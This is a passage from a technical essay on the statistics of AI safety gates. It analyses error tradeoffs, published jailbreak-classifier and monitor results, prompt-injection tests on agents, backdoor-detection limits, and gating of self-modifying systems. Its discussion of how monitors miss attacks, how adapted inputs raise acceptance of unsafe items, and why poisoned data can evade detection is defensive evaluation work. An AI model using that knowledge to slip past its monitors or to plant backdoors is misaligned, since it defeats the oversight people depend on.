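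Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to let many of the easier searches through. This makes sense because a false acceptance does little harm if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than earlier models. That implies a higher cost ratio or a higher base rate, but Anthropic gives no error rates for this choice, so outsiders can't work out the ratio.

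Sometimes the gate with the lowest expected loss rejects every case. In the earlier example with five signals, the highest likelihood ratio was 40. If 5% of cases are unsafe, the rule rejects everything once a false acceptance is more than 760 times as bad as a false rejection.

### Fixing δ in advance

The Neyman–Pearson approach fixes δ and doesn't require knowing the base rate or how bad each kind of error is. This is its main attraction, because both are hard to estimate. Unsafe requests are rare and written to look safe, and nobody has a good estimate of the harm done by helping with a biological weapon. The gate's owner can also check a limit on δ using only unsafe examples, so a regulator could audit it.

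Under the cost rule, using the wrong base rate can substantially raise the total cost. Suppose the true base rate is 1 in 1,000 and the cost ratio is 10,000, but the owner believes the base rate is 1 in 10,000. The gate then accepts 67 unsafe requests a day instead of 12, and the total cost roughly doubles. Overestimating the base rate tenfold raises the total cost by about half, so in this example it is better to guess high.

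The argument against a fixed δ is that it still involves a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, but hides it. In the example above, an owner who picks 1% because it is a round number has in effect decided that one accepted unsafe request is as bad as 12,000 refused safe ones. If the base rate falls tenfold and δ stays at 1%, the implied ratio rises to about 120,000. It seems best to fix δ where the harm is severe and hard to quantify, then calculate the implied ratio and ask whether anyone would defend it.

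*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers set the thresholds of classifiers that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. They limited the share of harmless requests refused, then caught as many jailbreaks as they could. On WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, the limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals for multi-turn queries and a total of 5% for single-turn queries. This is the Neyman–Pearson problem with the two errors swapped. It still leads to a gate on the frontier if the score is good enough, and it keeps the product usable. But it puts no limit on δ, so if attacks become harder to detect, the threshold stays where it is and more of them get through.

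### Why accuracy and area under the curve mislead

Accuracy is the share of all items that the gate handles correctly:

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-\pi)\,\text{TPR} + \pi\,(1-\delta).$$

In the example with a million requests, accuracy is 75.0% for the gate with a δ of 1%, 95.7% for the gate with a δ of 10%, and 99.9% for a gate that accepts everything. The threshold that maximises accuracy reaches 99.91%, but it accepts 79% of the unsafe requests. Maximising accuracy is the same as using the cost rule with a ratio of 1, which treats accepting an unsafe request as no worse than refusing a safe one.

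Balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and 1 − δ, avoids the worst of this problem because it ignores the base rate. But it also implies a cost ratio, (1 − π)/π, which is 999 in the example. Maximizing balanced accuracy there gives a δ of 6.7%, regardless of how much harm a false acceptance would do.

As the bell-curve table showed, a gate can have a large area under the ROC curve and still have a low TPR at low δ. Two detectors with the same area can even have very different TPRs there. Suppose the unsafe scores of both detectors follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Safe scores have a mean of 3.16 and a standard deviation of 2 under detector A, and a mean of 1.58 and a standard deviation of 0.5 under detector B. Both detectors have an area of 0.921.

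| δ | TPR of A | TPR of B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90.6% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 82.6% | 72.5% |
| 1% | 66.2% | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 51.4% | 0.13% |

At a δ of 0.1%, A accepts half of the safe items, while B is hardly better than accepting at random. B compensates by accepting more safe items than A at high values of δ, where no safety gate would operate.

Real judges differ in the same way. Ray tested language models as judges on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks for AI agents. Llama-3.3-70B had an area of 0.85 and Qwen2.5-7B had 0.86. With thresholds calibrated to a 10% limit on δ, Llama blocked 78% of the harmless tasks and Qwen blocked 32%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Llama ended up with a δ of 3% and Qwen with 7%. Relaxing the limit to 20% barely changed either gate, presumably because the judges gave many tasks the same score and the threshold could move only in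 large jumps. An owner who looked only at the area wouldn't know about this constraint.

Ray suggests stating the requirement as a point on the curve instead, such as a δ of at most 5% with at most 10% of safe items blocked. Only an area under the curve very close to 1 guarantees that a judge meets such a requirement.

### Published error rates

The results below come from four sources besides Ray's tests. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the successors, including a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activations. The Astra system card reports a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives detection rates for the monitors on an earlier model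 family.

| Gate | Unsafe cases | δ | Safe cases | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | violations in 60 hand-picked tool calls | 15% | the rest of the 60 | 91% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 35 attack goals from AgentDojo | 46% | 97 ordinary tasks | 90% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 5,681 jailbreak attempts | under 5% | 5,000 user conversations | about 99.6% |
| Best probe, 2026 | about 7,000 attack conversations | at least 1.4% | WildChat | about 99.9% |
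| GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards | SecureBio's harmful requests | 33.8% | SecureBio's benign requests | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | the same test | 17.1% | the same test | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 monitors, biology | deliberately hard cases | 5.2% | none reported | none reported |
| GPT-5.6 monitors, cybersecurity | deliberately hard cases | 19.4% | none reported | none reported |

These rows can't be ranked against each other because each test used different cases. Llama-Guard-3-8B, for example, flags 85% of the hand-picked violations but only 54% of the goals in AgentDojo, a test environment where attackers plant instructions in data that an agent reads. It blocks similar shares of safe items in the two tests, 9% and 10%. Ray's explanation is that the model learned to recognise harmful content, which a planted instruction to send a payment need not contain. The 54% is also imprecise because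 it is based on only 35 goals, of which the model flagged 19. The 95% confidence interval for δ runs from about 30% to 62%.

The 2025 classifiers faced 5,681 attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The attempts used attack techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data, so the result is good evidence about new techniques, but it is weak evidence about questions beyond those ten. For safe cases, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations, a net increase of 19 refused conversations.

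#### Attack success rates

Papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, which can understate δ because it counts prompts that would have failed even without a classifier. Sharma and colleagues sampled the prompts that people had written to attack their first system. About 14% succeeded against the model with only its ordinary safety training, and 0.5% succeeded once the classifiers were added. Among the prompts that worked without the classifiers, about 0.5/14, or 3.6%, still got through. For the same reason, the 1.4% attack success rate of the 2026 probe is only a lower bound on δ.

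That first system also refused about 44% of all traffic. An improved version refused about 1.7% and had a lower attack success rate on the same sample. Both errors fell, so the improvement can't come from moving the threshold. However, the attackers had written their prompts against the older system, which may make the new one look better than it is.

#### Refusals in live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those queries may have been unsafe, so the system would refuse at most roughly 0.05% of safe queries, which means a TPR of about 99.95% or higher.

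This is about a third lower than the 0.073% of production traffic refused by a rebuilt version of the older design in the paper's own table. The paper compares it instead with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement. Different topics, thresholds and traffic presumably account for most of the difference between 0.38% and 0.073%.

The average can hide frequent refusals in one subject, as with Fable 5's launch figure. If 1 query in 100 concerns chemistry or biology and all the false blocks fall on those queries, a system that flags 0.05% of all queries could be blocking up to 5% of the chemistry and biology ones. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions.

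The robustness figure for the live system is harder to convert to δ. Cunningham and colleagues count "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that extract detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and divide by the number of queries the attackers sent. The final system had one in about 198,000 queries, and the rebuilt older design had 13 in 695,000. These rates aren't δ, because a single vulnerability can take thousands of failed queries to find and can then be reused. The difference between them could also be due to chance. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

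#### System cards with both errors

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI seems to have made its gate stricter without making it better at telling safe requests from harmful ones. In SecureBio's test, δ fell by half, but refusals of benign requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. If the scores for safe and harmful requests followed bell curves of equal width, their centers would be 2.7 standard deviations apart for Sol and 2.6 for Astra, which is consistent with a higher threshold on much the same ROC curve.

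OpenAI's own biology test, which covers the models' refusals without the monitors, points the other way. Astra handled 99.8% of severe requests safely, compared with 94.3% for Sol, while the share of benign requests not refused fell from 98.9% for Sol to 97.8% for Astra. On the same assumption, the separation rises from 3.9 to 4.9, which is a real improvement. But the two tests used different requests, and when rates are this close to 100%, a handful of cases can change the calculated separation substantially.

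OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims a "Pareto improvement" for Astra, meaning that it makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. That claim concerns difficult requests across many subjects. In both biology tests, Astra refused more benign requests than Sol.

OpenAI reports only recall (1 − δ) for the GPT-5.6 monitors, and a monitor that blocked everything would have 100% recall. OpenAI also says that the cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before and can cause friction for benign users. The increase in blocking could come from either a better classifier or a stricter threshold.

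In cybersecurity, checking the prompt catches 74.9% of cases, checking the model's output catches 79.8%, and overall recall is 80.6%. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, it would be about 95% if the two checks missed cases independently, so they seem to miss mostly the same cases.

#### Counting refusals

Language models used as judges sometimes refuse to answer, and how those refusals are scored can determine the result. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models screened toxin and benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the benign sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences.

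If a refusal blocks the sequence, Opus has a δ of at most 23.6% and a TPR of at most 93.4%. The paper's main scoring instead excludes refusals. The detection rates measured under the two conventions differ by about a factor of ten. Counting refusals as blocks is right for a gate if a refusal stops the item in practice. But a refusal doesn't establish that the model recognised the toxin, and a model that refuses because a topic sounds alarming might not refuse the same sequence under a blander description.

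### A checklist for a reported result

1. **Does the result give both δ and TPR, measured at the same threshold?** If the source uses "positive" for unsafe items, convert the names first. If it gives an attack success rate, find out how many of the attacks work without the gate.

2. **How many unsafe and safe cases were there, and how many were independent?** Ray calibrated 23 judges at four limits each, which makes 92 gates. Of these, 24 blocked everything. Another 42 had a measured δ within the limit but a confidence interval that went above it, and only 26 stayed within the limit on both counts.

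3. **Where did the unsafe cases come from?** Attacks written against an older system tend to make a new gate look good, and a set built from a system's past failures tends to make it look bad. Check who labelled them, too.

4. **Which safe cases did the testers use?** A TPR over all traffic can hide a much lower one for biologists or security engineers.

5. **Did anyone tune the gate on the test cases?** Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for combining pairs of classifiers to minimise attack success on the test set itself. Equal weights did almost as well for their best pair, so the effect there is probably small.

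6. **What is the base rate where the gate will run?** Multiply both error rates into daily counts before judging them. If the base rate is unknown, the share of traffic that the gate blocks gives an upper limit. A gate that blocks 0.05% of requests and catches at least half of the unsafe ones can't be receiving more than 1 unsafe request in 1,000.

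## Unsafe cases that are unknown, shift or respond to the gate

The Neyman–Pearson lemma assumes that unsafe items come from one known distribution. A real gate receives several kinds of unsafe item in unknown proportions, and people may change what they send once the gate starts rejecting it. The lemma still applies if the owner can identify the hardest unsafe population the gate might receive and plan for it, but planning for that population lowers TPR, often by a lot.

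### Two kinds of unsafe item

Suppose a gate observes one of three signals, and every unsafe item is either fraud or malware:

| Signal | Share of safe items | Share of fraud | Share of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 1% |
| C | 20% | 79% | 79% |

If all unsafe items were fraud, the best gate with a 1% limit would accept only signal A, for a TPR of 40%, but it would let through 20% of malware. The best gate against malware accepts only signal B and lets through 20% of fraud. A gate that keeps δ within 1% for both kinds can accept signals A and B only one time in 21 each, so its TPR is 3.8%.

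No gate does better. A gate that accepts at most 1% of fraud cases and at most 1% of malware cases also accepts at most 1% of an equal mixture of the two, so its TPR can't exceed the mixture's frontier. Signals A and B each make up 10.5% of the mixture, which gives them a likelihood ratio of 3.8, so the frontier at 1% is 3.8%. Statisticians call the mixture with the lowest frontier the least favourable distribution. *Approximate Least-Favorable Distributions and Nearly Optimal Tests via Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2025) treats the same problem with any number of candidate distributions and finds this mixture by convex optimisation.

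An owner might limit only the average δ. If 95% of past unsafe items were fraud, a gate could accept signal A about half the time, with an average δ of 1% and a TPR of 20.5%, but it would let through 10% of malware. If the fraudsters then switched to malware, δ would rise from 1% to 10% with no change in the gate.

This conflict disappears when one ranking of the observations is right for every kind of unsafe item. Suppose scores follow bell curves of equal width, with means of 0 or less for the unsafe kinds and a mean above 0 for safe items. For each unsafe kind, the likelihood ratio rises with the score (a "monotone likelihood ratio"), so the best gate is a threshold on the score. If the owner sets the threshold to meet the false-acceptance limit for the unsafe kind with the highest mean, every other kind passes less often. No gate that meets the limit for every kind can have a higher TPR,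 because none can have a higher TPR while meeting it for that hardest kind alone. By the Karlin–Rubin theorem, the same gate is best for any safe mean above the unsafe ones. But this requires unsafe kinds that differ only in their position on a single scale, and fraud and malware in the table differ in which signals they produce.

### Planning for the hardest case

Often an owner has a model of the unsafe population but doesn't fully trust it. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, studied this situation for tests that multiply the likelihood ratios of many observations. A single ratio close to zero or infinity can override all the others in such a test, so one bad observation can decide the result. Huber let the true distribution lie anywhere in a neighbourhood of the model. In one version, a share 1 − ε of items follow the model and the rest can be anything.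 The test with the best worst-case error rates then clips each ratio between two fixed numbers c′ and c″:

$$L_{\text{clipped}}(x) = \max\bigl(c',\, \min(c'',\, L(x))\bigr).$$

This is the ordinary likelihood ratio between two particular distributions, called the least favourable pair. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, give the formulas. The unsafe member of the pair is

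$$q^-(x) = \begin{cases} (1-\varepsilon)\,p^-(x) & \text{if } L(x) < c'' \\ (1-\varepsilon)\,p^+(x)/c'' & \text{if } L(x) \ge c''. \end{cases}$$

The unknown unsafe items all lie where observations look safest, with just enough of them to keep the ratio from exceeding c″. The safe member is built the same way at the other end of the scale, where observations look least safe.

At low δ, even a small ε can greatly reduce the TPR. For two bell curves with a separation of 3 and a limit of δ = 0.1%, the lemma gives a TPR of 46%. Now suppose that ε = 1% of unsafe items can produce any observations at all, while the safe population stays as modelled. The likelihood ratio then has a maximum of about 46, so the TPR can be at most 4.6%. To reach that, the gate must randomise, accepting only about 8% of the items above its threshold. If it always accepted some observation, the unknown 1% could consist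 entirely of that observation and the false acceptance rate would be at least 1%, so a gate that didn't randomise would have to reject everything.

Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, worked out when a single pair is enough. Let v(A) be the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to an event A. The reduction works if both sets of distributions satisfy

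$$v(A \cup B) + v(A \cap B) \le v(A) + v(B)$$

for all events A and B (plus some technical conditions), and this is in a certain sense also necessary. They noted that all the neighbourhoods in common use at the time qualified. Newer ones may not. According to *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026), neighbourhoods based on divergences guarantee a worst-case test only in the limit of many observations.

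The neighbourhoods also can't be too large. Saha and Ramdas point out that if ε measures total variation distance, the safe and unsafe neighbourhoods overlap once ε reaches half the distance between the two models. The same distribution could then be either safe or unsafe, so no useful test exists. For bell curves with a separation of 1, this happens when ε reaches 19%.

An owner may be able to rule out arbitrary contamination and worry only about drift. Suppose the unsafe mean can move towards the safe one by at most s standard deviations. The hardest case is the full shift, which leaves a separation of Δ − s, so the best guaranteed TPR is

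$$\text{TPR} = \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\delta_0) + \Delta - s\bigr).$$

With Δ = 3 and a limit of 0.1%:

| Largest shift s | TPR if the threshold allows for the shift | δ after the shift if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 27.8% | 0.48% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

A gate built for a shift of 1 has a TPR of 13.8% whether or not the shift happens. If the unsafe mean never moves, the gate's δ is about 0.002%, far below the limit, so it rejects more safe cases than necessary. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) makes this objection to worst-case tests in general and proposes a sequential test that gathers evidence faster when the data are easier to tell apart. That could help an owner who watches one account over many messages, but not a gate that has to decide from a single request.

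### Tampered training data: an unsafe population that could be anything

Worst-case planning needs some limit on what the unsafe population can be. Research on backdoors shows what happens when that limit is too loose. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. One well-known example is a traffic-sign classifier that reads a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

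*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a detector can tell tampered training data from clean data. If the detector is given both the clean distribution and the attacker's, this is an ordinary Neyman–Pearson problem. The likelihood-ratio test then achieves the lowest possible average of the error rates on clean and tampered cases. That minimum is ½ − ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and tampered data sets.

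Suppose instead that the detector is given the clean distribution, but the only information it has about the attacker's distribution is that it is at least some distance from the clean one. If the data can take infinitely many values, then for every detector there is a clean distribution and an attack against which it does no better than guessing. For data with finitely many possible values, Pichler and colleagues calculate how large the training set must be before a 10% error rate is possible. With a required distance of 0.999, the minimum for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, is about 10⁹⁴² images. The minimum is achievable only for the smallest tables of data.

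A simple attack shows why the minimum number of examples is so large. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all possible images, and the attacker secretly picks a random thousandth of those images and draws every tampered example from them. The two distributions are 0.999 apart, but unless some image appears twice, a tampered data set looks just like a clean one to anyone who doesn't know which images were picked. Averaged over the attacker's possible choices, the tampered population is almost identical to the clean one, so the frontier falls to the diagonal. Repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the number of images the attacker can use.

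This attack also exposes a weakness in the result. The theorem requires tampered data to be far from clean data, but it doesn't require the tampering to do any harm. A random selection of ordinary images with correct labels, for example, would plant no backdoor. Pichler and colleagues partly answer this with a toy example, in which an attacker who knows the detector changes a classifier's decisions without changing the detector's test statistic. The example covers only one simple family of detectors, so some detector might still catch every attack that does real damage. They acknowledge that detection can work in specific scenarios, and conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the attacker or the data.

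They also complained that almost all published defences had been tried only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate (1 − TPR here) reported for clean ones. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, later surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most still don't discuss what the defence does to a clean model, though the share that do has grown. About 58% of the papers consider an attacker who adapts to the defence. When Abad and colleagues ran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, a large image collection, only one both stopped the attacks and kept the model accurate.

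*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is more hopeful for defenders who have examples of the trigger. If the model learned the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of poisoned examples, a defender can recover the rule by rerunning the training procedure that installed it. The defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attack's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule either rose together or both stayed at chance.

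This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the defender can learn what the attack looks like from labelled examples. Getting those examples may be the hard part. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the model's weights directly, and recovering a rule from examples is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Recalibrating after a shift

An owner also needs labelled examples when an ordinary unsafe population changes. A threshold calibrated on last year's unsafe items guarantees nothing about this year's. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025) study how to combine many old examples with a few new ones. Earlier theory assumed that the class with the error limit, here the unsafe one, stays the same.

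Their method first uses the new examples to shortlist classifiers that meet the limit on new unsafe items, within a tolerance, and do nearly as well as possible on new safe items. A few new examples can't show which of these classifiers have a low δ, so the method keeps the ones with the lowest error on the old unsafe examples. If the old safe examples are consistent with the new ones, it then uses them to choose among the remaining classifiers. If the old data are irrelevant, the guarantee is about as good as with the new data alone.

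That fallback is weak at low limits. The tolerance on δ is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of new unsafe examples, and 1/√n is still 5% when n is 400. An owner with a limit of 0.1% would do better to recalibrate from scratch, which takes about 3,000 new unsafe examples for 95% confidence.

Those examples shouldn't come only from the gate's rejections. Reviewers can easily find unsafe items there, but the unsafe items that the gate accepted went unnoticed. Calibrating on the rejected items alone would set the threshold too low.

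### When people adapt to the gate

Once people know what the gate rejects, they have a reason to send something else, and the examples used for calibration stop being representative.

Ray measures the damage with a robustness margin. Suppose an adversary can alter what the gate observes, within some fixed budget, without changing the item itself or whether it is unsafe. The margin r is the largest increase in δ that any such alteration can cause, at any threshold. A gate calibrated to a limit of δ₀ on past cases then guarantees only

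$$\delta \le \delta_0 + r$$

for a single decision, on average over calibration sets. If the owner knows r and it is smaller than δ₀, calibrating to the stricter limit δ₀ − r restores the original guarantee. For bell curves with a separation of 3 and a limit of 1%, a margin of 0.9% lowers the highest possible TPR from 75% to 46%. If the margin is 1% or more, this repair leaves only the gate that rejects everything.

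Ray tested one fixed alteration on 11 judges, all at the same threshold. For eight judges, δ rose by 20 to 60 percentage points, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. Since r is the worst case over all thresholds, these estimates put r far above a 1% limit for those eight. The margin might be smaller at a stricter threshold, but the owner would have to establish that separately.

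Testing alone can't establish the upper bound on the margin that the repair needs, because a successful alteration gives only a lower bound. A month of failed attempts to beat the gate is some evidence that the margin is small, but it doesn't bound what a more skilled or more patient person could do. A certificate from past cases should therefore state which alterations it covers.

### When a rejection changes the next proposal

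A gate can change the items it receives even without an adversary. A user whose request is rejected may rephrase it, and an AI agent whose action is rejected will usually try another. The one-step frontier then no longer describes the whole process.

Ray's controlled model includes this feedback. It specifies how the environment and the agent respond to each decision, and it relates the number of safe proposals the gate rejects over an episode to the chance that it accepts any unsafe one. If the model is finite, a linear program gives the exact trade-off frontier.

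In Ray's worked example, the agent makes one proposal and, if the gate rejects it, a second. Of the first proposals, 40% look suspicious, and 80% of those are unsafe. The other 60% look fine, and 20% of those are unsafe. Second proposals all look the same, but 60% are unsafe when the first one looked suspicious, and 2% when it looked fine. The gate may accept an unsafe proposal in at most 5% of episodes.

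| What the gate can use | Safe proposals rejected per episode |
|---|---|
| the full history | 0.55 |
| the current score and the step number | 0.86 |
| one fixed threshold on the current score | 1.14 |

The best gate rejects both proposals if the first looked suspicious. If the first looked fine, the gate accepts it about 35% of the time, and otherwise rejects it and accepts the second. Rejecting a proposal that looks fine helps here because the retry is much safer, which a one-step analysis would not show.

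An owner also cannot work out the effect of feedback from logs recorded without a gate. An example adapted from an argument of Ray's uses two systems, A and B. In both, the first proposal is unsafe 10% of the time, its score gives no information about its safety, and the second proposal is always safe if the first was accepted. If the first was rejected, the second is always safe in A but unsafe half the time in B. Without a gate there are no rejections, so the two systems produce identical logs. But a gate that lets nothing unsafe through rejects an average of 0.9 safe proposals per episode in A and 1.4 in B.

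The alternative is to run the system with the gate and without it. Ray did this with a small language-model agent working through tasks in which an attacker had planted instructions. There were 389 pairs of a task and an attack goal, and Ray ran each pair under every condition:

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded only without the gate | Attacks that succeeded only with it |
|---|---|---|
| strict | 34 | 5 |
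| lighter | 29 | 22 |

The strict gate clearly reduced attacks, but in a larger set of 949 runs it blocked 78% of all the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. The lighter gate blocked 12% of actions in those runs. In the paired runs, the difference between the lighter gate's 29 and 22 could easily be chance.

Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking one action can steer the agent into a different attack. That is plausible, but the agent's behavior also varies between runs. Two runs without a gate, over the same 389 pairs, had 45 and 38 successful attacks, so at least seven pairs changed outcome for some other reason. The five attacks that succeeded only with the strict gate could therefore all be noise. Some of the 22 that succeeded only with the lighter gate probably are too, and comparing the two ungated runs pair by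 pair would indicate how many.

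## Spreading one risk budget over many decisions

A gate with a δ of 0.1% that receives 5,000 unsafe items will almost certainly accept at least one. That is tolerable for most gates, but it is more serious when a mistake can't be undone. For example, when an AI system rewrites its own parameters, an unsafe change may affect every later version. Scrivens asks whether a gate on such a system can keep its total risk finite and still accept improvements forever.

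### Two conditions for a gate that never stops

Let δₙ and TPRₙ be the gate's two rates at the nth proposed change. Scrivens requires

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \text{TPR}_n = \infty.$$

The condition on δ leaves a chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe proposal. If every proposal were unsafe and the decisions were independent, the chance of rejecting them all would be the product of the terms 1 − δₙ. As long as no δₙ equals 1, that product is positive exactly when the sum of δₙ is finite. The condition on TPR rules out a gate that ends up rejecting nearly everything. If the sum of TPRₙ is finite, the expected number of accepted safe changes is finite, and the system eventually stops changing.

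A gate with a fixed threshold breaks the first condition if its δ is positive, however small. A gate therefore has to become stricter over time, which lowers its TPR. Whether it can meet both conditions depends on how fast its TPR falls.

### The impossibility proof

Suppose that δₙ is at most c/nᵖ for some p above 1. The Hölder–Rényi bound limits each TPRₙ to Cδₙ^β, where β = (α − 1)/α, so

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \text{TPR}_n \;\le\; C\,c^{\beta} \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^{p\beta}}.$$

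The sum on the right is finite if pβ is above 1, or equivalently if the order α is above p/(p − 1). If the populations have a finite Rényi divergence of such an order, the gate can't meet both conditions. Bell curves have a finite divergence of every order, so the result covers them for every p above 1.

For example, suppose the bell curves have a separation of 1 and δₙ is 0.61/n², which adds up to 1 over all n. Even if every proposal were safe, the best gate would accept only about 3.8 of them on average over an infinite run. The Hölder–Rényi bound with order 3 gives a limit of 7.0 on that average.

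Scrivens also gives a proof without Hölder's inequality. For a safe change x, let U(x) be the share of unsafe changes that look safer than x. The best gate can accept x at step n only if U(x) is at most δₙ, so it accepts x in at most (c/U(x))^(1/p) steps. The average of this count over safe changes is an upper bound on the total TPR, and in his example it is about 13% tighter than the Hölder bound.

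The limit still applies to a gate that learns from experience, because learning only changes which point on or below the frontier the gate uses at each step. The proof also holds when the populations change, provided that a single number bounds the Rényi divergence at every step. Scrivens writes that this version needs p > α, but that is an algebra slip, because pβ > 1 whenever p > α/(α − 1), the same condition as before.

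### The ceiling for a fixed number of decisions

Real systems run for a finite time, so the more practical question is how much a gate can accept in N decisions if its false acceptance rates may add up to at most B. The frontier is concave, so the average TPR over the N decisions can't exceed the frontier's height at the average δ:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{TPR}_n \;\le\; N \cdot \text{TPR}^*(B/N).$$

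Here TPR*(δ) is the height of the frontier at δ. A gate reaches this ceiling by staying on the frontier and giving every decision the same share of the budget, B/N. This requires knowing N, the number of decisions, in advance. An owner who doesn't know N has to reserve some of the budget for later decisions, for example by using the schedule 0.61/n².

The table gives the ceiling for a budget of 1. The five signals come from the lemma's example, where the highest likelihood ratio is 40. The last column uses a frontier where TPR is the square root of δ.

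| Decisions | Five signals | Bell curves, Δ = 1 | Bell curves, Δ = 3 | TPR = √δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 9.2 | 75 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 33 | 2,360 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 87 | 39,800 | 1,000 |

The columns differ because of the safest-looking observations. The ceiling equals B times TPR/δ, and TPR/δ is the average likelihood ratio of the items that the gate accepts. Spreading the budget over more decisions makes δ smaller for each one, so the gate can accept only observations with higher ratios. If the ratio never exceeds M, this eventually stops helping, because each TPRₙ is at most Mδₙ and the total is at most M·B for any schedule and run length.

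For bell curves the ratio has no maximum, so the ceiling keeps rising, roughly in proportion to

$$\frac{e^{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(N/B)}}}{\sqrt{\ln(N/B)}}.$$

This grows more slowly than any power of N. The result is universal, as Scrivens says, in that it holds for every way of spending the budget, but growth this slow is specific to bell curves. With the square-root frontier, the ceiling grows as √N. In general, full overlap implies only that the ceiling grows more slowly than N, because TPR*(B/N) falls to zero.

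### Schedules that meet both conditions

The impossibility theorem doesn't cover every schedule with a finite total. For example, the rates δₙ = 1/(n ln²n), starting from n = 2, add up to about 2.1. Scrivens concedes that the best gate may "in principle" meet both conditions on this schedule, and for bell curves we can prove that it does.

Every item the gate accepts has a likelihood ratio of at least e^(Δt − Δ²/2), where t is the gate's threshold, so TPRₙ is at least δₙ times that number. For small δₙ the threshold is above √(ln(1/δₙ)), which is at least √(ln n). Therefore, for all large n,

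$$\text{TPR}_n \;\ge\; e^{-\Delta^2/2}\,\frac{e^{\Delta\sqrt{\ln n}}}{n \ln^2 n}.$$

The exponential eventually outgrows ln²n, so TPRₙ is eventually larger than 1/n, and the sum of 1/n is infinite.

The number of safe changes this gate accepts grows without limit, but too slowly to be of much practical use. With a separation of 1 and the schedule scaled to a total of 1, the gate accepts about 9 safe changes in the first million steps and about 1.5 more in the next nine million.

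For other populations, the total of δₙ can be finite while the total of TPRₙ is infinite. On the square-root frontier, this happens with δₙ = 1/n^1.5 and TPRₙ = 1/n^0.75. The theorem doesn't apply there because it requires a finite Rényi divergence of an order above 3, and for this frontier the divergence is infinite from order 2 upwards. If some safe changes produce observations that unsafe changes never do, the gate can accept those safe changes forever with a δ of zero.

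### The classifier experiments

In his companion paper, Scrivens ran three gates for 500 steps on random changes to the robot's controller. The first was a small neural network trained once on 200 labelled changes. The second had the same design but was retrained every 50 steps. The third combined a control barrier function, which measures distance from danger, with a boundary that adapted over time.

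| Gate | Average δ | Average TPR | Sum of δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 37% | 42% | 183.6 |
| Retrained | 2.7% | 1% | 13.5 |
| Adaptive | 9% | 5% | 45.2 |

The retrained gate rejected everything after step 42. Both it and the adaptive gate accepted unsafe changes at a higher rate than safe ones, so they did worse than a gate that accepts at random. Overlap between the populations of safe and unsafe changes can't explain this, because the frontier never falls below the diagonal.

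Scrivens then tested fifteen more classifiers, each trained on 1,000 examples. Each classifier's false acceptance rates added up to between 49 and 89, and its TPRs to between 64 and 112. In a separate test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, all five classifiers had a slightly higher total false acceptance rate than total TPR.

He correctly counts all of these as failures of the two conditions, but they result from how he ran the tests. According to one of his captions, the baseline classifiers operated at their "natural operating thresholds", and nothing in the tests lowered δ on a schedule. Any gate run this way accumulates risk in proportion to the number of steps, so even one with bell curves ten standard deviations apart would fail.

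The tests on synthetic bell curves make this plain. For 500 decisions and a budget of 1, the ceilings are:

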